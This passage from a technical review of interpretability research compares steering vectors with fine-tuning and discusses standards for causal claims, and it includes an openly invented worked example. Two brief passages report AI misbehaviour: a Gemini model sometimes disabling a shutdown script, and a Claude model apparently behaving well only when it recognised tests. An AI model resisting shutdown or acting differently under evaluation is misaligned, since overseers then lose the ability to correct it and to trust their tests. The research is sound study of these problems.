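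| Gemma-2-9B | SPLIT | 1.62 | 1.64 | 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 1.13 | 1.32 | 1.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SPLIT | 1.43 | 1.64 | 1.65 |

In Gemma, the choice of training objective mattered more than whether training changed weights or activations. An untrained difference-of-means vector scored only 1.06 there. A study that compares a trained weight update with an untrained vector would therefore mostly measure the effect of training. However, the test covered only ten concepts, and changing one matrix is a weak version of fine-tuning.

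Xu and colleagues also found that the three forms respond similarly to increasing strength. Preference for the concept rises and then levels off, while the probability of a usable answer falls. They measure both from a matched pair of answers, one with the concept and one without. If these have probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02, the preference is the log of their ratio, $\ln(0.06/0.02) \approx 1.1$, and the utility is the log-odds of giving either answer, $\ln(0.08/0.92) \approx -2.4$. This measure of utility would also fall if the model switched to an equally good answer outside the pair. To explain the shared pattern, they suppose that strong interventions push activations away from the region that training prepared the network to handle. Their curve fits the preference data very well, but it has nine adjustable parameters, and many mechanisms could produce a curve that rises and levels off.

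Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, tested directly whether a better score goes with a closer internal match. They wanted steering to imitate a prompt instead of a fine-tuned model. For each token of a response, they subtracted the model's activation without the steering instruction from its activation with it. The size of this difference varied greatly between tokens, so the usual method of adding the same vector everywhere is a poor copy of what a prompt does. Their replacement computes a separate strength for each token from the activation itself:

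$$h + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)\,z$$

The intervention was trained either to reproduce the prompted model's activations or only to make the prompted model's responses more probable. The best versions beat prompting and LoRA variants on two subsets of AxBench. But where a single direction approximated the prompt's effect poorly, training only on the responses could score better. An intervention can therefore become a better substitute for the prompt in its results while copying the internal process less accurately. This reasoning isn't specific to prompts, so it should also apply to interventions that imitate fine-tuning.

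### One vector per layer, trained by reinforcement learning

Mathematics is a harder test for steering than keeping to one theme, because a model has to carry out many different steps. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained one fixed vector per layer by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct boxed answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, that is 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or 131,072 numbers. They used the same procedure to train all the weights and, separately, rank-4 LoRA adapters. The table gives accuracy in per cent when training and testing used the same collection of problems.

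| Problems | Trained part | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Nothing | 0.6 | 29.3 | 1.1 | 66.0 |
| | All weights | 78.9 | 86.5 | 76.5 | 87.2 |
| | Vectors | 73.8 | 79.9 | 70.4 | 87.2 |
| | LoRA | 76.5 | 85.4 | 74.2 | 85.4 |
| MATH | Nothing | 1.5 | 28.7 | 0.8 | 32.5 |
| | All weights | 44.5 | 70.4 | 27.4 | 52.4 |
| | Vectors | 51.4 | 65.3 | 22.1 | 50.8 |
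| | LoRA | 53.7 | 69.4 | 24.3 | 50.4 |

The vectors restored most of the gain from full training. They fell more than four points short of full training in eight of 16 cases, counting those that trained on one collection and tested on the other. LoRA narrowed the gap in all eight but closed it in only one, so the paper's statement that LoRA always closes it is too strong. The vectors also beat full training in five cases. The authors suggest that this is because changing fewer numbers prevents overfitting. Poor settings for full training may also explain it, since the authors tried only a narrow range.

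The base score of 1.1 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K must partly reflect answers in the wrong format, since another study measured 37.8 per cent with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. A steering vector can easily be trained to correct the format by making the model box its answers.

Sinii and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies skills the base model already has. They explicitly assume that a steering vector can strengthen existing features but can't create new ones. Their conclusion depends largely on this assumption, which isn't true in general. For example, a unit that outputs 1 when $x_1 + x_2$ exceeds 0.5, where each input is 0 or 1, computes "or". Adding −1 to the sum makes it compute "and". A fixed vector can therefore change what a unit computes, and with vectors in every layer, such changes could build on one another. It remains plausible that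 so few parameters mostly redirect existing abilities, but the scores alone don't establish this.

In a follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) investigated what the vectors do. On six mathematics benchmarks, vectors in every layer brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 42.9 per cent, compared with 43.8 for full training, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 25.8, compared with 26.4. The untrained models scored 14.3 and 11.7 when they sampled tokens according to their probabilities, as the trained ones did. Always choosing the most probable token raised the untrained Llama's score to 21.5, an increase two thirds as large as the one from full training. For this model, much of the benefit may therefore come from less random choices.

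They then trained one layer's vector at a time. In Qwen, a vector in the last layer alone closed about half the gap to full training. No later layer can process this vector, so it can only make some tokens more probable and others less. It acted mainly on the first token of the answer, where it made "To" more probable. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the untrained model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama, the token was "Step" and the effect was smaller.

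The vector in the second-to-last layer worked differently. It kept more than half of its benefit in Qwen and about 70 per cent in Llama when it bypassed the final attention step, so much of its effect ran through the last MLP block. Vectors in different layers thus achieved similar scores in different ways. An early vector also caused state changes nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained for later layers. If steering vectors with similar scores can differ this much, a score close to that of full training can't show that they reproduce its internal changes.

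Vectors from one model also helped some related models but not others. Vectors from the base Qwen2.5-1.5B gave its instruction-tuned version 94 per cent of the benefit of its own vectors, while those from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made the instruction-tuned 7B model worse. Some useful directions evidently survive further training, but not reliably.

### A base model guided by its trained version

Thinking models are language models trained to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) propose that the base model can already perform the individual steps, such as checking a result or splitting up a problem, and that training mostly teaches when to use each one. To test this, they built a hybrid in which the base model writes and the thinking model decides which kind of step comes next.

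In the version published at ICML in 2026, it works as follows:

1. A small sparse autoencoder sorts sentences from the thinking model's reasoning into categories, typically 10 to 20, such as "problem decomposition" or "numeric calculation".
2. The base model reads the thinking model's solutions. Wherever its own top prediction differs from the next token, gradient descent adjusts a steering vector for the current category, and a small network that sets its strength, to make that token more probable.
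3. When the hybrid solves a new problem, the thinking model reads the text so far. Its activations determine the category, and the base model receives the corresponding vector.

Hybrids closed about 76 per cent of the accuracy gap with thinking models trained by reinforcement learning, but only about 11 per cent of the gap with distilled models, which learned by imitating the written reasoning of a much larger model. In one pair of 32-billion-parameter models, steering affected about 12 per cent of tokens. On a competition problem with the answer 17, the unsteered base model failed. The hybrid first got 1, wrote that this seemed too low, and then found values that gave 17.

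The first version, from October 2025, by contrast headlined a recovery of up to 91 per cent, which came from the best pair on the MATH500 benchmark. The thinking model in that pair was QwQ-32B, which the first version classed as trained by reinforcement learning and the later version classes as mixed. The best recovery for a distilled model was 82 per cent of a gap of only 2.2 percentage points on GSM8K. The first version also suggested that distillation, too, may mainly teach timing, which is hard to reconcile with a recovery of 11 per cent.

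Low recovery in the distilled pairs may mean that distillation teaches new skills and reinforcement learning doesn't, since a distilled model learns from text that its base model might never have written. But the intervention may also have been poor. The same four pairs of base and distilled models averaged 34 per cent on MATH500 in the first version. The prompts, the training data for the vectors and the way of setting their strength changed between versions, but the models did not. In one distilled pair, 82 per cent of the steered tokens on MATH500 were classed as restating the problem, which seems unlikely to help much with solving it.

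High recovery is ambiguous as well. The first version included a general vector, which the researchers trained on random stretches of the thinking model's reasoning, and tested which parts of the best hybrid mattered:

| Model | Accuracy on MATH500 | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.4% | 0% |
| General vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
| General vector, random directions for the categories | 77.2% | 60% |
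| General vector, right directions at random times | 77.8% | 63% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% | 91% |
| Thinking model | 86.4% | 100% |

Choosing the right vector at the right time added about seven points, which supports the claim that timing matters. But a general push towards the thinking model's style was enough to close well over half of the gap, without any information about which kind of step should come next. The word "To" was similarly enough for Qwen.

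The prompts may contribute to this. In the ICML version, the base model and the hybrid receive only the question, in a question-and-answer format, so that no instruction prompts the reasoning. The thinking model is also told to reason step by step. This makes the comparison between base and hybrid fair, but a better prompt might have closed part of the gap to the thinking model.

The inference about timing is also weak because the thinking model's knowledge can reach the hybrid by two routes. The vectors are trained using the thinking model's next tokens, so they may carry information about how it reasons as well as when. The thinking model also chooses a category repeatedly while the hybrid works. Venhoff and colleagues argue correctly in the first version that 15 vectors hold too little information to dictate the answers to hundreds of problems, but the sequence of choices can hold far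 more. One choice among 15 categories carries up to $\log_2 15 \approx 3.9$ bits, so 60 steered tokens could carry about 234 bits, whereas a whole number below 1,000 takes only 10. The category names make it seem unlikely that the thinking model passes on answers in this way, but the small number of categories doesn't rule it out.

The hybrid can't replace the thinking model because it needs that model at every step, and it takes more compute to run. It is useful as a diagnostic, but the diagnosis would be more convincing if something that couldn't solve the problems itself chose the steps equally well, such as a small classifier reading only the base model's activations.

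## How should a study test and report each claim?

The conclusion that training mostly teaches a model when to reason depended on an assumption about what the thinking model could pass on to the hybrid. Many interpretability papers rely on similar assumptions, and Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that authors should have to state them.

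### Stating the assumptions

Their slogan is "Validation is not identification." A validation metric, such as recovery or IIA, measures the effect of an intervention. Identification is the further argument that this result points to one mechanism rather than another. For activation patching, Lin and Liu list three assumptions that the argument needs:

1. Circuit completeness: the components under study account for every causal pathway behind the behaviour.
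2. Pathway exclusivity: patching doesn't switch on a parallel circuit that is normally dormant.
3. Metric sufficiency: the metric reflects the property that the researcher cares about.

The direction that Makelov and colleagues found in an unused MLP block has a large effect even though it violates pathway exclusivity, so a large effect doesn't show that this assumption holds. Some claims don't require completeness. "This head carries the subject's number" can be true even if a second head carries it too, but "these heads are the agreement circuit" is false if it leaves out a head that also carries the number.

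Lin and Liu first audited ten papers, hand-picked from four areas of the field. A single coder searched the main text of each. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. The coder found no complete test that could have proved a paper's claim wrong, and only three partial ones. Five papers treated a validation metric as causal support without separately stating their assumptions, and three more did so with caveats. The other two, one by Makelov and colleagues, did not treat a metric this way, and both were written to expose failures of existing methods.

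Some of these judgements look harsh. For example, the audit gives Wang and colleagues' indirect-object paper no credit for falsifiability, although their greedy search for the circuit's worst gaps effectively tested whether the circuit was complete.

For a second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers:

| Question | Same answer | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of claim does the abstract make? | 80% | 0.56 |
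| Does the paper disclose its assumptions? | 57% | 0.26 |
| Does it include a test that could prove it wrong? | 77% | 0.52 |
| Does it use a validation metric in place of an assumption? | 77% | 0.43 |

Kappa corrects the observed agreement $P_o$ for the agreement $P_e$ that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

The figures for disclosure imply a $P_e$ of about 0.42, so the coders did only moderately better than two people guessing in the same proportions. The number of papers that used a metric in place of an assumption was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements. They take the low agreement on disclosure as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but it could just as well mean that the coding rules were unclear.

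The coders also saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. Lin and Liu acknowledge this limit but still present as robust their finding that none of the 30 papers has a dedicated section on assumptions. An abstract can hardly show whether the main text has such a section, so this finding adds almost nothing to the evidence from the ten papers that somebody searched in full. Whatever the counts, papers should disclose their assumptions, because readers can't judge a causal conclusion without knowing what it assumes.

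Lin and Liu propose a five-part rule. A paper should say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim, and name the strategy that supports the claim. It should list its assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each. For every core assumption, it should offer a test, a sensitivity analysis or a description of what finding would count against it. It should also explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails. Lin and Liu borrow the practice from econometrics, where stating assumptions gave people something specific to dispute, though it didn't end disputes. They answer the objection that interpretability is engineering by saying that authors who make no causal claim can describe their results without causal words.

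Joshi and colleagues suggest which words each kind of evidence supports. In their scheme, a probe supports "is decodable from", an intervention supports "mediates" or "is sufficient for", and "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit" need counterfactual evidence. A language model annotated the 186 claims in their study, with human oversight and checks by other models. Of these claims, 53.5 per cent could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. The share fell to 47.0 per cent when the researchers did not count phrases such as "the circuit" that may be only naming habits.

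### Scores, verdicts and guidelines

Other proposals from 2026 ask for more evidence, not only for more disclosure. In their survey, Barez and colleagues recommend evaluating every method on five dimensions:

- attribution faithfulness, or whether importance scores match measured effects
- completeness, or how much of the behaviour the explanation covers
- stability across seeds, settings and paraphrases
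- causal validity, which combines necessity, sufficiency and specificity
- human interpretability, or whether the explanation helps people predict or repair the model

They want researchers to report all five, along with failures and baselines such as random directions, single neurons and supervised probes.

They give formulas for each dimension, and admit that the metrics aren't uniquely correct and that thresholds may be arbitrary. Specificity, for example, is the absolute effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of the absolute effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. An intervention with an effect of 3 on the target and 0.1 on each of ten controls scores 3/4, or 0.75. With a hundred such controls, the same intervention scores 3/13, or about 0.23. Their measure of consistency across paraphrases gives a perfect score to any effect that is identical on every paraphrase,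 even one in the wrong direction. Both scores are useful only when reported with the raw effects.

Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for judging claims about circuits, also has five dimensions but does not add them into one score. Its *Design Principles* gives the example of an IIA of 0.48 for subject-verb agreement at one MLP block. Readers cannot tell whether this is evidence of a mechanism without the scores for random vectors, an untrained model, a control task and other seeds. The framework instead gives each claim a verdict. Five verdicts are ranked, from lowest to highest: proposed, causally suggestive, mechanistically supported, triangulated, and validated within a stated scope. Two others, underdetermined and disconfirmed, are outside the ranking. Each verdict is reported with the strongest evidence, the weakest evidence and the main gap, and a claim's weakest dimension limits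 how high a verdict it can receive.

This format is more informative than a number, but the ladder also has problems. According to Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts*, a claim can't rise above "proposed" until an ablation shows that the component is necessary. A head with a good backup may fail that test even though the model uses it on every input. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) make this point about redundant pathways and conclude that necessity is always relative to the interventions and contexts tested.

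The ladder also mixes mechanism with generality. "Triangulated" requires both agreement between independent methods and success on new kinds of prompt or another model size. A mechanism that many methods confirm on only one kind of sentence therefore stays a level lower, and readers can't tell why from the label alone. Lamsiyah and colleagues avoid this by setting a separate standard for each claim. Strong evidence for a mechanistic role includes tests of alternative pathways, while strong evidence for task control includes matched baselines and checks for side effects and persistence.

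The framework's rules are also hard to apply consistently. Under them, partial evidence doesn't place a claim between two levels, yet Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* rates the indirect-object circuit "Causally suggestive, approaching Mechanistically supported."

Researchers also disagree about who should set the standard. Lin and Liu want conferences to add their rule to submission checklists. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. They cite two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study later found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed. A checklist applied to either paper alone might not have revealed this. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where people can post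 replications, criticisms and negative results at any time, and where guidelines develop from what proves useful. Barez and colleagues, who include several of the same people, describe this proposal as still largely conceptual. The platform would also depend on researchers volunteering for work that brings them little credit.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler standard in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, that claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Their example is a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. Researchers can't use such text to tell a neuron that responds to doctors from one that responds to men. Only text that includes female doctors or men who aren't doctors can show whether the model has a bias. The proposed standard calls for this particular experiment, which researchers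 might not run if they were only required to report more metrics.

### Usefulness as the test

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* sets out the pragmatic position, which starts from a different goal. It explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now favours "Measuring progress with empirical feedback on proxy tasks", which are measurable problems that stand in for a larger goal. To judge a proxy task, the team asks "if you succeeded on it, would you actually update toward believing you'd made progress".

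The team's main evidence is its own experience with sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 improving how accurately they reconstructed activations, but learned little about whether they were useful. It learned far more by trying them on tasks. For example, the team had expected classifiers built on sparse features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The autoencoders remained helpful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. The team also recommends trying simple methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the researchers read its written reasoning, without examining its activations, and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. After they made the priority of shutdown explicit in the prompt, it always complied.

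Joshi and colleagues draw a different lesson from the same classifier failure. They think success on a proxy task justifies a wider conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations that would solve the proxy but fail at the real goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* partly agrees. It gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, and so does well on a benchmark but misses strategic deception. It recommends continuing to test the proxy on different data.

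Usefulness sometimes depends on mechanism, as one of the team's own success stories shows. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, showed no misaligned behaviour in tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8 per cent. Treating that figure as the rate the tests had hidden assumes that subtracting the vector mainly reduced awareness and didn't cause misbehaviour in some other way. This is a claim about what the intervention does inside the model, so it needs the kind of controls Lin and Liu ask for. A much weaker claim would have been enough if the aim had only been to find examples of bad behaviour to investigate.

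The two camps agree more than their slogans suggest. The DeepMind team writes that for a project that aims at understanding, the proxy task "can just be making some empirical, falsifiable prediction". *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) takes a middle position, arguing for judging research by the concrete decisions it makes possible outside the field, but also for keeping exploratory work. The camps disagree more sharply about which models to study. The examples that Mechanistic Validity considers fully validated all come from toy models, while the DeepMind team thinks toy models, and even GPT-2 small, are too far from current systems to be reliably useful to study.

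### A constructed case

The following case is constructed: the researcher, the two models and every number are invented. The researcher has used DAS to find a direction $u$ in model A, in the residual stream at the last token of prompts like "The key to the cabinet". She thinks it carries grammatical number. Before opening the test set, she writes down three claims:

1. Model A uses $u$ to choose the verb.
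2. The method works on other sentences and in other models.
3. Steering along $u$ can replace fine-tuning the model to write "The team are".

Her score is the logit difference between "are" and "is", which averages +3 after plural subjects and −2 after singular ones. Patching along $u$ from plural runs into singular runs raises the score from −2 to +2.5, a recovery of 0.90. So far she can claim only that changing the state along $u$ changes the verb on these prompts.

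Copying the whole state at the same place raises the score to only +1. The direction therefore has an effect of 4.5, compared with 3 for the whole state, and she can't attribute the excess to the network. She retrains DAS to match the whole-state effect, gets a direction with an effect of 3.0, and uses that one from here on. The whole-state result supports the claim that this place matters for the verb, but not yet a claim about the direction itself.

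Next she moves the state equally far along 99 random directions. The largest effect is 0.3, which gives a p-value of 1/100. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which studies whether models' explanations reflect the real causes of their answers, sets a harder test by requiring an intervention to beat a matched one that carries no information about the variable. She therefore patches along $u$ from one singular sentence into another, and the score moves by 0.1. Patching from "The children by the window" moves it by 2.8, while patching from "The bus by the window" moves it by 0.1, so $u$ isn't just a marker for a final "s". These results support the label "number", but they don't show whether the patch changes the score through the route the model normally uses.

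To check the route, she holds later attention weights at their unpatched values, and 2.8 of the effect of 3.0 remains. She then clamps later MLP neurons to their natural ranges, which lowers the patched score from +1.0 to +0.8. This loss is 0.08 of a typical natural score of 2.5, so unusual activity in these neurons contributes little. The opposite patch, from singular into plural runs, lowers the score from +3 to +0.2. Together with the earlier controls, these results support a limited version of the first claim: on these prompts, model A's choice of verb depends partly on number along $u$. The word "partly" is needed because the patch accounts for only 3 of the 5 points between singular and plural. The clamping test could also have missed a pathway that uses neuron activity within the natural ranges.

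New prompts give these recoveries:

| Sentences | Whole state | Direction $u$ | Pairs that moved the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original kind | 0.60 | 0.60 | 2% |
| New nouns | 0.59 | 0.58 | 3% |
| With a relative clause | 0.55 | 0.51 | 6% |
| With an extra adverb | 0.52 | 0.07 | 38% |

The second claim holds for new nouns and relative clauses but fails for adverbs. In the adverb sentences, the state at this place still affects the verb, but its component along $u$ has almost no effect. If the whole state had also had no effect, she would have suspected that the information travelled by another route. The failure rules out the general claim that model A encodes number along $u$, but it doesn't change the limited claim about the original prompts.

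She repeats the procedure in model B, where the scores average +4 and −2. Whole-state patching has an effect of 3.9 and the new direction has an effect of 4.1, so the sizes match well. However, clamping lowers the patched score from +2.1 to −1.8, a loss of 1.3 times the typical natural score of 3. Most of the effect therefore depends on neurons going outside their usual ranges, so the result supports the claim that the method can change the verb in a second model, but not that model B normally uses the direction.

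For the third claim, she returns to model A and tests 500 sentences with collective nouns, where she wants "are", and 500 with other singular subjects, where she wants "is". She trains the LoRA adapter on the same number of examples as the direction.

| Method | "Are" after collective nouns | "Is" after other singular nouns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 485 |
| Instruction to use British English | 440 | 480 |
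| $u$ added everywhere | 460 | 290 |
| $u$ added when a classifier detects a collective noun | 455 | 475 |
| LoRA | 465 | 480 |

Adding $u$ everywhere raises the total from 545 to 750 but makes at least 195 correct answers wrong. This supports the claim that $u$ controls the verb, but counts against using it as a repair. With the classifier, steering comes close to LoRA in both columns, and the difference of ten collective nouns could easily be chance. This supports the weakest version of the third claim, that the two methods score equally. The plain instruction does nearly as well without any training, so a pragmatic researcher might stop here and use that.

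To test whether the outputs are equal, she compares the steered model with the LoRA model on the collective nouns. They choose the same verb in 430 of 500 sentences, or 86 per cent, and would agree on about 85 per cent if their errors were independent. Two LoRA runs with different random seeds agree on 95 per cent, so steering isn't equivalent to another run of the same training. Finally, she copies the base model's values along $u$ into the LoRA model, which still writes "are" in 455 of the 465 sentences where it had succeeded. LoRA evidently gets most of its effect without changing the values along $u$ at this place, which counts against the claim of equal internal changes.

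### Matching results to statements

| Pattern of results | Strongest statement it permits |
|---|---|
| A learned direction beats random ones, with no whole-state reference | Changing this direction changes the verb on the tested prompts |
| The direction has a much larger effect than the whole state | The direction gives control here, but the excess is no evidence about the network |
| The effect matches the whole state, same-number swaps do nothing, and the effect survives the downstream checks | On these prompts, the verb depends at least partly on number along this direction, as far as the checks can detect |
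| The effect matches the whole state but mostly disappears under clamping | The intervention works, possibly by a route that the model doesn't normally use |
| The mechanism checks succeed, but the direction fails on new sentences | The mechanism claim holds for the original kind of sentence only |
| The effect holds across prompts and models, with no mechanism checks | The method works in the tested range |
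| Two explanations pass every test | One of these explanations may be right, and a named experiment could separate them |
| Steering matches LoRA on the target but breaks other answers | Steering equals training on the target score only |
| Scores and side effects match, but individual answers differ | Steering can replace training where only overall scores matter |
| Individual answers agree as often as those of two training runs | Steering can replace training on inputs like these, though perhaps by different internal changes |
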